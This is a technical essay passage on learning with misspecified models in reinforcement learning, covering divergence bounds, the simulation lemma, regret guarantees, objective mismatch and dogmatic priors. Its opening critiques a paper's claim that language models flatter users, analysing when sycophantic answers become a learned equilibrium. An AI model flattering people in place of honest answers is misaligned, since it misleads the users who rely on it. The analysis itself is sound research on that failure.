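The abstract of *Epistemic Traps* calls such failures "structural necessities". The theorems support a weaker claim, even if we grant that language models learn with this one parameter. When p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, honesty and flattery are both equilibria. Constant flattery is the only outcome when p_S is above ½ and p_H is below it, but an agent that knew the true rates would also flatter in that case. Misspecification makes some flattery unavoidable only when both rates are below ½. For example, the agent flatters in one answer out of three when p_S is 0.3 and p_H is 0.4.

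Even this result depends on the model's assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1. Suppose the agent still used one parameter but assumed that the rates add up to 1.4, and the true rates were 0.6 for flattery and 0.8 for honesty. An agent that always flattered would learn that flattery's rate is 0.6, infer that honesty's is 0.8, and switch to honesty. The agent's hypotheses would then include the true one, and constant flattery would no longer be an equilibrium. *Epistemic Traps* presents its version as a simple representative of many possible misspecifications, and the experiments don't measure which of them, if any, a language model has.

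A second parameter wouldn't guarantee honesty either. If an agent estimates honesty and flattery separately but has only flattered, it may believe that honesty earns less than 0.6, and it will never see evidence to the contrary while it keeps flattering. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and trying honesty often enough would end it. The one-parameter agent can also come to prefer honesty, but only once it has been honest in more than a quarter of all rounds so far, because it counts each approval of flattery as evidence against honesty.

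## How does a divergence between two environments limit the difference in reward?

In the examples so far, we could calculate the agent's loss exactly. That is rarely possible in larger problems, but we may know roughly how far a model's predictions are from the truth. A short chain of inequalities turns this distance into an upper limit on the lost reward.

### From probabilities to reward

Let f be any quantity that stays between a and b, such as the reward from one round. Then

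|E_P f − E_Q f| ≤ (b − a) · TV(P, Q)

We can turn P into Q by moving probability from outcomes that are more likely under P to outcomes that are more likely under Q. The total amount moved is TV(P, Q), and moving an amount m changes the expected value of f by at most m(b − a). When the coin agent takes the bias to be 0.6, its error about a stake equals this limit of 0.1, so no smaller bound holds in general.

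The inequality also covers whole histories. A policy π produces one probability distribution over histories in the true environment μ, which we can write μ^π, and another in the model ν, written ν^π. Total reward is a function of the history, so if it has a range of R,

|V(π, μ) − V(π, ν)| ≤ R · TV(μ^π, ν^π)

where V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ. The observations may depend on each other and on the whole past.

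When the agent discounts future reward, we can get a slightly tighter bound by treating each reward separately, as Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) do in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An early reward depends only on the early part of the history, where the two environments have had little time to diverge, and later rewards count for less.

Over many rounds, even similar environments become easy to tell apart. A coin with a bias of 0.6 gives 56 or more heads in 100 tosses about 82 per cent of the time, while a fair coin does so about 14 per cent of the time. The total variation distance between the two sequences is therefore about 0.685. For an agent that stakes 100 times, the whole-history bound is 68.5, although the model overestimates the total reward by only 10.

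### Pinsker's inequality and the Hellinger distance

It is usually impractical to compute the total variation distance between long histories, whereas KL divergence adds up over time. *Pinsker's inequality* connects them:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

To prove Pinsker's inequality, let A be the event on which P and Q differ most, and let p and q be the probabilities they give it, so that TV = |p − q|. Recording only whether A happened can't increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to show that the divergence between coins of bias p and q is at least 2(p − q)². Both quantities are zero when q = p. As q moves away from p, the divergence grows at a rate of |q − p| / (q(1 − q)), and 2(p − q)² grows at a rate of 4|q − p|. The divergence grows at least as fast because q(1 − q) is at most ¼. For the fair coin and the model of 0.6, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.101 on the total variation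 distance, which is actually 0.1.

The Hellinger distance limits total variation from both sides:

H² ≤ TV ≤ H · √(2 − H²)

Both inequalities follow from writing |P − Q| as |√P − √Q| · (√P + √Q). The second factor is at least as large as the first, which gives the lower limit, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the upper limit. If B = Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) is the overlap between the distributions, then H² = 1 − B and the upper limit is √(1 − B²).

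The overlap also leads to a better bound for large divergences. By Jensen's inequality, KL(P ‖ Q) is at least −2 ln B, and so at least 2H². Substituting this into √(1 − B²) gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Fellows and colleagues use:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − exp(−KL(P ‖ Q)) )

Pinsker's bound is tighter when the divergence is small, but it exceeds 1 and provides no information when the divergence is above 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 whenever the divergence is finite.

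KL divergence can be infinite even when the total variation and Hellinger distances are tiny. Suppose a coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000 and the model is a two-headed coin. The total variation distance is 0.001, the Hellinger distance is 0.022, and the model overestimates the value of a stake by only 0.001. But KL(truth ‖ model) is infinite, because the model assigns tails zero probability. Pinsker's inequality also holds with the arguments reversed, because total variation is symmetric. KL(model ‖ truth) is only 0.001, which bounds the total variation distance by 0.022. This version is harder for an agent to use, because its log loss lets it estimate KL(truth ‖ model), which averages over the true distribution.

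### Adding up the divergence over time

The probability of a history is a product in which the policy contributes the probability of each action and the environment contributes the probability of each observation. In the ratio of μ^π to ν^π the policy's factors cancel. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over true histories gives the *chain rule*:

KL(μ^π ‖ ν^π) = Σₜ E [ KL( μ(· | hₜ, aₜ) ‖ ν(· | hₜ, aₜ) ) ]

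Here hₜ is the history before step t, aₜ is the action, and the expectation is over histories that the policy produces in the true environment. If every round starts afresh, the sum is the number of rounds times the action-weighted divergence used to define Berk-Nash equilibrium, so actions that the policy never takes don't contribute to it either.

Total variation has no such equation. The distance between whole histories is at most the sum of the expected distances at each step, and it can be much smaller. The overlaps of independent tosses multiply, so the overlap between the fair coin and the 0.6 model is 0.9949 for one toss and 0.602 for 100 tosses. The Hellinger bound on the total variation distance over 100 tosses is therefore 0.80. The KL divergence is 2.04 nats, which gives bounds of 0.93 by Bretagnolle–Huber and a useless 1.01 by Pinsker. The true distance is 0.685.

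### The simulation lemma

We can also follow the error step by step instead of comparing whole histories. Consider a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, so that the total discounted reward is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The model has the right rewards, but in each state, after each action, its probabilities for the next state may be off by up to ε in total variation. Fix a policy, and let V(s) and V̂(s) be its true and predicted values from state s. The immediate reward is the same in both, so for each action the difference between them is

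γ · [ Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) · V̂(s′) + Σ P(s′) · (V(s′) − V̂(s′)) ]

where P and P̂ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state s′. The first sum is at most ε/(1 − γ), because V̂ has a range of at most 1/(1 − γ). The second is at most D, the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. So D ≤ γ(ε/(1 − γ) + D), and solving for D gives the *simulation lemma*:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

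One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the amount of future reward each error can affect. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, out of a maximum of 100.

An error this small can have nearly that much effect. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, but the model predicts a 0.001 chance at each step that it will break down permanently. The true value is 100 and the model's is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 91.0, so they differ by 9.0.

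The lemma assumes that the model is accurate in every state. Expanding the recursion instead of taking the largest difference shows that only errors in states the policy visits in the true environment matter, and that errors at later visits are discounted more. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the rest of the environment and still predict this policy's value well.

### Which route gives the better bound?

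Suppose the model's divergence from the truth is 0.000002 nats per step for 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. By the chain rule, the total divergence is 0.0002 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.01. The total reward ranges from 0 to 100, so the difference in value is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.

If we instead apply Pinsker's inequality at every step, the total variation distance is at most 0.001 each time. An error in the first step can affect 100 rewards, an error in the second 99, and so on. The difference in reward is therefore at most 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5.

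The whole-history method is better here because it adds the divergences before taking the square root. Its bound grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5, while the other bound grows with the square of the number of steps. A fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.501 have exactly this divergence. If each round gives a reward of 1 when heads outnumber tails so far, the model overestimates the expected total reward over 100 rounds by about 0.54.

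| True environment and model | True difference in value | Step-by-step bound | Whole-history bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, model of 0.501; each round pays if heads lead | 0.54 | 5 | 1 |
| Fair coin, model of 0.6; 100 separate stakes | 10 | 10 | 101 |
| Machine that never breaks, model in which it may; γ = 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 22 |

The step-by-step route gives a tighter bound in the other two cases. When an agent makes separate stakes, each toss affects only one reward, which a bound on whole histories can't reflect. For the machine, a total variation distance of 0.001 comes with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, about 500 times that of the nearly fair coin. If we swap the roles, so that the machine can break and the model rules this out, the KL divergence is infinite and the whole-history route through KL gives no useful bound, while the step-by-step bound is still 9.9.

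### What planning in the wrong model can cost

These bounds limit how badly a model misjudges one policy. An agent uses its model to choose among policies, and it may choose the wrong one. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment μ, and π̂ the best policy in the model ν. The agent's regret is

V(π*, μ) − V(π̂, μ) = [V(π*, μ) − V(π*, ν)] + [V(π*, ν) − V(π̂, ν)] + [V(π̂, ν) − V(π̂, μ)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of π* plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. If the model's estimate for every policy is within D of the true value, the regret is at most 2D. In the simulation lemma example, this bound is 19.8 out of 100.

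The agent's experience limits only the error about π̂, the policy it follows. The overconfident worker's model is exactly right about the chosen effort of 0.618, but it gives the best effort a value of 1.354 when the true value is 1.5. Adding the two errors bounds the worker's regret by 0 + 0.146, and the actual loss is 0.073. A bound that used only the error about π̂ would be zero, which is too low. Published bounds usually avoid this problem by requiring the model to be accurate for every policy. Fellows and colleagues, for instance, take twice the largest error over all policies.

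Overestimating the value of the best policy does not raise this bound on regret, and neither does underestimating the value of the agent's own policy. The coin agent values keeping correctly and overestimates the value of staking by 0.1, so its regret is at most 0.1 per round. This is half the bound from the general formula and twice the agent's actual loss of 0.05.

### When an agent comes to value its own policy correctly

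Agents' models improve as they learn, and in some cases the error about their own policy goes to zero. The central result is the merging of opinions theorem, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose that every event to which the mixture M gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Then, with probability one, M's predictions *merge* with the truth, meaning that the total variation distance between M's predictions and the true probabilities goes to zero, even for events that depend on the entire infinite future. Hutter (2009) states in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that the condition is also necessary.

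If the mixture M has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment μ a positive weight w(μ), then it gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. M therefore can't rule out anything that can happen, which is enough for its predictions to merge with the truth. For a fixed policy, with future discounted reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, M's error in expected reward after any history is at most the total variation distance between the predicted and true futures. Merging sends this distance to zero, so the error also goes to zero. Leike and colleagues use this result, which Leike (2016) calls *on-policy value convergence* in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, where he works with countable classes that contain the truth.

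The agent sees only the histories that its policy produces, so the theorem doesn't cover its estimates of other policies. In the formula for regret, the theorem implies that the overestimate of π̂ goes to zero, but not that the underestimate of π* shrinks. An agent that never deviates from its policy because it wrongly believes that deviating leads to hell can therefore estimate its own policy's value perfectly forever and still underestimate π*.

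With a misspecified class, merging can fail completely. If the coin is fair, the long-run frequency of heads is ½ with probability one. Models that set the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.6 both give this event probability zero, and so does any mixture of them. The total variation distance between the mixture and the true coin over the infinite future is therefore 1 at every time. The error in value is only 0.1 per stake, because total variation over an infinite future includes differences that hardly affect any single reward.

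But the condition for merging is weaker than realizability. The mixture must not rule out anything that can happen over the long run. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.5 for the first 100 tosses and 0.6 from then on. An agent that considers only constant biases of 0.3 and 0.6 has no true hypothesis. But both models give every sequence of 100 tosses some probability, and the 0.6 model is correct after that, so the mixture meets the condition and its predictions merge with the truth.

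Hutter proves a similar theorem for *minimum description length* (MDL) learning, which uses a single model at a time. After data x, it picks the model Q that minimizes −log₂ Q(x) + K(Q), where K(Q) is the number of bits needed to describe Q. If the true distribution is in a countable class, the chosen model's predictions merge with those of the true distribution, even though MDL may keep switching between models forever. The theorem does not assume that the data are independent or stationary.

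Neither method has a general rate when the predictions cover an infinite future. In one of Hutter's examples, the class contains an endless sequence of ones and a sequence of n ones followed by zeros. If the second is true and the first is simpler, the learner has no evidence of its mistake until the ones stop, and n can be as large as we like.

Hutter also concludes that, even for MDL, the truth must be at least close to some model in the class. A common claim is that MDL, unlike Bayesian learning, works when the truth is outside the class. But the results supporting this claim cover cases such as a truth that models in the class can approximate arbitrarily well, and there are similar results for Bayesian learning.

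### A regret bound with a misspecification term

Fellows and colleagues study *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't experiment before deployment. Their agent forms a posterior over models of a Markov decision process, and then follows the policy with the highest expected value under that posterior. For each policy π, they define the *posterior information loss* I(π) as the KL divergence from the truth to a model, averaged over the posterior and over the states and actions that π would produce in the true environment. States that come early get more weight, since an error there affects every later prediction. Their theorem is

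regret ≤ 2R · max over π of √( 1 − exp( −I(π) / (1 − γ) ) )

where R is the range of reward per step divided by 1 − γ.

In the proof, the factor of two comes from comparing policies, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces total variation with KL, and the chain rule splits the divergence into one term per time step. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the mixture's divergence is at most the posterior average of the models' divergences. If the planner doesn't find the best policy for the posterior, the bound also includes its shortfall.

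When the class contains the truth, I(π) falls roughly in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of transitions, under standard regularity conditions. The regret bound then falls like 1/√N. When the class doesn't contain the truth, I(π) has a floor. Fellows and colleagues measure misspecification by ε_miss, the smallest average KL divergence of any model in the class. An average over the posterior can't be lower than the minimum, so the bound can't go below

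2R · √( 1 − exp( −ε_miss / (1 − γ) ) )

however much data there is. (In this formula ε_miss is for the policy that makes it largest.) For γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε_miss = 0.000002, this is about 2.8 out of 100. If ε_miss is 0.0204, as for the fair coin and the 0.6 model, it is 187, so the bound is useless. It drops below the maximum possible regret only when ε_miss is less than about 0.29(1 − γ), or 0.0029 nats per step in this case. A long horizon thus requires a very accurate model before the theorem guarantees anything.

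The same calculation applies to the amount of data. Fellows and colleagues plot their bound for a class that contains the truth, with the unknown constant set to 1, and find a long plateau before the bound starts to fall. They interpret the plateau as the minimum amount of data the agent needs before it benefits. With γ = 0.99, the bound stays above the maximum regret until there are about 350 transitions per parameter. The agent's actual regret may fall earlier, since this is only an upper bound.

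Fellows and colleagues also propose using the information loss in practice. If the true transitions are Gaussian and the models share their variance, the loss splits into the squared error of the posterior's average prediction and the posterior's spread. As data accumulate, a misspecified agent's spread shrinks but its squared error doesn't, so a persistent gap between the two suggests that the agent is confident and wrong. However, the practical estimate averages over the recorded data, while the theorem concerns the states that the worst policy would visit, so a low estimate supports the bound only if the data cover those states. They acknowledge that value estimates are biased where coverage is poor, and rely on disagreement among their models to reveal this.

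Many guarantees in this field have no misspecification term because they assume realizability. For example, *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the data needed when the transition probabilities are inner products of d unknown features of the current and next states. It also shows that many smooth environments are within ζ of this form, with a number of features that grows like 1/ζ², but leaves the regret of an agent in such an approximate environment to future work. Even if the guarantee carried over, halving ζ would take four times as many features and, since the required data grow like d³, 64 times as much data.

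### Sequence models and wrong priors

An agent can also use a trained sequence predictor in place of a prior and a set of explicit models. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news site that must decide which new articles to show. The site trains a model on past articles to predict each reader's response from the article's text and the earlier responses. To choose an article, it uses the model to generate all the responses it hasn't seen, then shows the article with the best average across observed and generated responses. If the model is exact, this is a form of Thompson sampling.

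Let L be the model's *excess prediction loss*, which is its expected total log loss on T outcomes of one action minus that of the true distribution. This is the KL divergence over all T outcomes. With |A| actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove that for any policy,

true regret ≤ regret in tasks that the model generates + √( |A| · L / 2 )

Both regrets are averaged over rounds and tasks and measured against the best single action in hindsight. The theorem assumes that different actions' outcomes are independent and that the order of each action's outcomes doesn't matter. The learned model may violate the second assumption. For Thompson sampling, the first term on the right is at most √(|A| ln |A| / 2T).

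The second term has the form of Pinsker's inequality applied to the whole table of outcomes. It has no factor of two and doesn't require the agent to try every action. This is possible because L measures the model's accuracy on full sequences of outcomes for every action, including those the agent will never take. The training data provide the information about untaken actions that the overconfident worker lacks.

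How the bound changes over time depends on why the model is wrong. If the model errs by a fixed amount κ on every outcome, then L = κT, and the penalty per round grows in proportion to √T. With ten actions and κ = 0.000002 nats, the penalty is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 1 after 100,000, when the bound is useless.

If only the prior is wrong, L never exceeds the KL divergence from the true prior to the agent's prior, however long the horizon. Cai and colleagues therefore derive a constant penalty of √(|A| · KL / 2) per round, where KL is the divergence between the priors for one action. The penalty doesn't shrink with time because an agent that wrongly judges an action to be bad may never collect the data to correct itself.

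They contrast this with a 2021 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, who measure the error in the prior by total variation. In the worst case over T rounds, an error of ε can raise the regret of a variant of Thompson sampling in proportion to εT per round, or εT² in total. Since an agent can't lose more than 1 per round, this growth must stop by the time T is around 1/ε.

If the priors for each action differ by ε in total variation, the distributions of the whole table differ by at most |A|ε. The regret per round has a range of less than 2, so its expected value under any policy changes by at most 2|A|ε, whatever the horizon. For ordinary Thompson sampling with a few actions and a long horizon, a wrong prior therefore can't cause a penalty per round that keeps growing with T. The penalty can keep growing only if the number of actions also increases with the horizon, as it might for a site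 with more new articles than it has time to test.

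## Why can the closest model lead to bad decisions?

A small enough divergence guarantees a small loss, but when every model is wrong, the one with the smallest divergence may not be the best to act on. KL divergence adds up a model's errors across everything it predicts, while the reward may depend on only a few of those predictions.

Suppose that at each step the agent sees a colour, red or blue, and gets a reward. The colour is red with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, independently of the colour. Action 2 always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has two models. Model A has the right probability for red but gives action 1 only a 0.4 probability of producing a reward of 1. Model B has the rewards right but gives red a probability of 0.9.

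| Model | KL under action 1 (nats) | KL under action 2 (nats) | Predicted reward of action 1 | Predicted reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.081 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Model A is closer to the truth whichever action the agent takes, so the agent's belief concentrates on A. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 14 to 16 steps on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of A. It then takes action 2 forever and loses 0.1 per step, although model B would have led it to the best action.

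B's divergence could still exceed A's even if B's mistake about any one colour were much smaller. If each step showed ten independent colours and B gave each a 0.6 probability of being red, its divergence would be 0.204 nats, compared with A's 0.081.

### Two causes, and the bounds that miss them

The agent goes wrong partly because it judges its models on colours as well as rewards, and partly because it stops taking action 1. Fixing only one of these problems isn't enough. If we force the agent to keep taking action 1, it gets plenty of evidence that 0.4 is too low, but the colours count even more heavily against B. If we hide the colours instead, B is exactly right, but both models predict a certain 0.5 from action 2, so an agent that starts out favouring A keeps taking action 2 and never gets evidence against A.

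| | Takes only action 2 | Keeps trying action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges models on colours and rewards | Adopts A, prefers action 2 | Adopts A, prefers action 2 |
| Judges models on rewards only | Keeps its initial belief | Adopts B, prefers action 1 |

In the last case, each try of action 1 adds an average of 0.081 nats of evidence for B, so about 85 tries move the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in B's favour.

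The bounds on reward error that come from divergence still hold here, but they don't help the agent choose. For action 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in A's predicted reward to 0.201 and the error in B's to 0.505, while the actual errors are 0.2 and 0. B's bound is loose because it has to hold for every reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the observation, including one that gives reward for red. Total variation has the same problem, with bounds of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. An agent that picks the model with the lower bound therefore picks A.

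When the agent takes action 2, the bound applies only to that action. A's on-path divergence is zero, so A's estimate of action 2's value is correct. But as with the overconfident worker, the bound doesn't limit how much A undervalues the better action.

A theorem by Xu and colleagues (2020) includes a term for this gap. As Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

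(√2 · γ · R / (1 − γ)²) · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π)

Here R is the largest reward, ε_M is the model's average KL divergence on data from the collecting policy, and ε_π is the largest KL divergence, over states, from the policy in question to the collecting policy. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so to apply it to the colour game we count the payoff as part of the next state. If the collecting policy never takes action 1, ε_π and the bound are both infinite for any policy that does.

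Occasional experiments barely improve this bound. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 10 anyway. Even if ε_M is zero, the bound is below 10 only when ε_π is under about 0.0015 nats. A policy that always takes action 1 meets this condition only if the collecting policy already takes that action at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues add that keeping the two policies close is often undesirable, since the agent usually wants to improve quickly on the policy that collected the data.

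### Objective mismatch

Many reinforcement learning systems work like the colour agent. They train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to plan. The simulation lemma seems to justify this training. But the training maximizes likelihood, while the goal is to maximize reward, a problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

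One study collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, it compared the likelihood the model gave to held-out data with the reward the agent earned by planning with that model. When the data came from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. When the data covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. A model's accuracy seems to matter mainly in the states that a good policy visits.

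In another experiment, the researchers searched for a model that predicted well but performed badly. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions hardly changed except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction led to a very different outcome. The experiment shows that a model with a high likelihood can still perform badly. It doesn't show how common such models are, because an ordinary training run would not search for them.

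Some of this may come from too little data or from prediction errors that build up over many steps, rather than from a class that is too small. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where the class is too small, in which a model predicts images but can't represent everything in them. Such a model may devote its capacity to the background, which has the same role as the colours and accounts for most of the pixels, and neglect a small moving object that the agent has to catch or avoid.

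A Bayesian agent can have this mismatch too. Wei and colleagues note that single transitions contain all the information needed both to learn the model and to choose the policy if the agent accounts for its remaining uncertainty when it plans, but that doing so is usually intractable. Computing power isn't the only obstacle, because the colour agent can keep an exact posterior and still end up certain of A.

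Lambert and colleagues gave transitions near the best trajectory more weight in training. This helped cartpole agents with small data sets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look fake. The resulting model is inaccurate by design. Wei and colleagues report that it tends to predict transitions towards states of high value, which may speed up learning. The algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues tested is only loosely based on their bound, so its good results are weak evidence for the theory.

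In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) gave agents a posterior over the parameters of a network that predicts future reward. In simplified Atari games, the agents did better when the experimenters sharpened this posterior, making them more confident than Bayes' rule allows. In the regression experiments with SafeBayes, by contrast, learning improved with less confidence. Van der Vaart and colleagues suspect that misspecification explains their result, and they found that the usual Gaussian prior and the usual Gaussian error model both fit badly. Using a better-fitting prior improved performance.

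### Models that only have to get the values right

If accuracy about colours isn't worth anything, the agent could ignore it when it compares models. Judging models on immediate reward is enough in the colour game, but in general it isn't, because an action also affects which state comes next. The agent needs the right reward and the right average value of what follows. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the *Bellman operator* computes

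T_π v(s) = E [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

where π picks the action a, and s′ is the next state. Planning algorithms apply this operation repeatedly until v settles. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if the operation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the sets.

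In the colour game, let the state be the colour just shown. If v gives red and blue the same number, the model's probability of red doesn't affect the expected value of v. Model B is then value equivalent to the true environment for every policy, while model A is value equivalent only for the policy that always takes action 2. If an agent starts planning from v = 0, every function it produces gives both colours the same value, so planning in B gives exactly the same result as planning in the true environment. Grimm and colleagues prove this for any set of functions that planning never leaves. They also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model when the learner fits only the transition probabilities.

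Their experiments tested whether this matters when models are too simple. In three small tasks, including a four-room maze and cartpole, they collected data by acting at random. They then fitted transition models of limited complexity, either by maximum likelihood or by matching Bellman updates, and planned with them. The agent earned more reward with the value-equivalent models, those fitted by matching Bellman updates, especially when the limit on complexity was strict. These results support value equivalence as a remedy for irrelevant detail. But the random data covered every action, so the experiments don't show what happens when the agent has no data on the best action.

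The method also requires knowing which functions matter, and this depends on the values the agent is trying to learn. Farahmand and colleagues proposed a version in 2017 that requires the model to do well for the worst function in a set, but this makes the optimization hard. Later versions use the agent's current estimate of the values. According to Wei and colleagues, Voelcker and colleagues (2022) found that this can fail badly early in training, when the estimates are poor. Voelcker and colleagues' own variant weights each prediction error by how sharply the value changes with that part of the state. It did about as well as maximum likelihood with large networks, and better when they made the networks smaller or added irrelevant variables to the state. This is consistent with the benefit coming from using a limited model well, though they tested only two simulated robots.

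### Good behaviour from wrong values

Even the values may not have to be right, since the agent only needs to rank the best action first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study when this is enough. In their simplest example, two actions have rewards of 20 and 3. The agent assumes that the rewards are 3θ and θ, and estimates θ by least squares. No θ fits both rewards, since data from action 1 alone give θ of about 6.7 and data from action 2 alone give θ = 3. Any mixture of data gives an estimate in between. These estimates are all positive, which makes 3θ larger than θ, so the agent always correctly ranks action 1 first.

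The size of the model's error doesn't determine whether the agent chooses correctly. If the rewards are 20 and 18, the best-fitting θ is off by 8.5 for at least one action, more than four times the difference between the rewards, but θ is still positive and the agent chooses correctly. If the rewards are 2 and 3, the best fit is off by only 1.75, but the agent prefers action 1 at every possible estimate and earns 1 less per round than it could.

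Banerjee and Gopalan call a reward vector *robust* if least squares ranks the best action first no matter how often the agent has tried each action. For a model with d parameters, one can check robustness by fitting the model exactly to each set of d actions that determines the parameters. Every least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these exact fits, so if they all rank the best action first, every estimate does too.

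Real rewards are noisy, but the agent's averages eventually come close enough to the true ones. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √T, provided the rewards would remain robust after small changes. The result covers an agent that takes a random action with probability 1/√t in round t, and LinUCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. The guarantee doesn't depend on how far the model is from the truth, but an agent can't know in advance that it applies, because that depends on the true rewards.

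Their extension to several stages is more fragile. One example uses value functions that all lie at a small distance ε from a constant. Fitting such a function to uniformly sampled data shrinks the differences between actions but keeps their order, so the agent still chooses well in the last stage. In the stage before, the agent can give up some immediate reward to reach a state with a larger prize. Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that it chooses correctly if the prize is larger than the alternative, but the inequality they derive requires the immediate sacrifice to be smaller than the difference between the prizes after shrinking, which is at most √2 · ε. When ε is small, the agent therefore refuses even a modest sacrifice, however large the prize.

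### When the reward changes

Model B's error about colours is harmless only while colours don't affect the reward. Suppose the agent can now also pay 0.7 at each step for a ticket worth 1 if the next colour is red. An agent that uses B buys the ticket because it expects to gain 0.2, but it loses 0.2 on average. With the 0.6 from action 1, it earns 0.4 a step. An agent that uses A refuses the ticket and earns 0.5, so B is now the worse model, although it was better for the old reward.

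In terms of value equivalence, the ticket adds a function that distinguishes red from blue, and B no longer gives the right update for it. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if the model class excludes it. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a model has 39,600 free probabilities. Matching 50 independent functions for every action leaves at most 20,000 free, and matching 100 leaves none. An agent that must be ready for any reward therefore has no details it can safely ignore.

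The same trade-off appears when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable for a single task, where the model can safely overfit to the states the agent visits, but becomes critical after a change.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied how much an agent trained only on reward knows about its environment. They made small changes to the states of a game and recorded how a network's predictions of future reward changed. The network had learned when a diamond can be collected and that food and water affect health. It also used the contents of the inventory as a sign of progress. All of these matter for the reward, but a shortcut such as the inventory could mislead an agent with a different goal.

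Agents with many goals seem to retain more information about their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers transition probabilities from an agent, and finds that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent learns to achieve longer sequences of goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) starts from the agent's estimates of the value of each action. Different environments can produce the same values for one reward, so those values are hard to reuse for a new task. The paper proves that the values for a suitable collection of goals determine the transition probabilities uniquely, and its algorithm recovered accurate models from only a few goals. Both results fit the shrinking sets of Grimm and colleagues, since an agent with more goals has to get more of the environment right.

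### A class that contains the truth can still lead to bad decisions

Neither value equivalence nor a larger model class helps an agent that never tries the better action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, whose class contains every computable environment. Under what they call a dogmatic prior, AIXI follows an arbitrary policy because it expects any deviation to lead to hell, a state with no further reward.

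Take any computable policy π, and let ξ be a mixture that gives every computable environment some weight. Build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. For a small number ε, the dogmatic mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one. Its weights sum to less than 1, which the theory allows. ν gives every observation the same probability as ξ does while the agent follows π, so no evidence can shift weight between them. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

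With value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If continuing with π has a value above ε under ξ, following π is the only optimal action. For ε = 0.1, the agent gives hell a weight of 0.91 and follows π, whichever policy π is, as long as it expects π to earn more than a tenth of the maximum.

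This agent predicts as well as one that uses ξ, because the two mixtures make identical predictions along its path, but it can still do worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. The agent follows π and earns a third of the maximum on average, while guessing at random would earn half.

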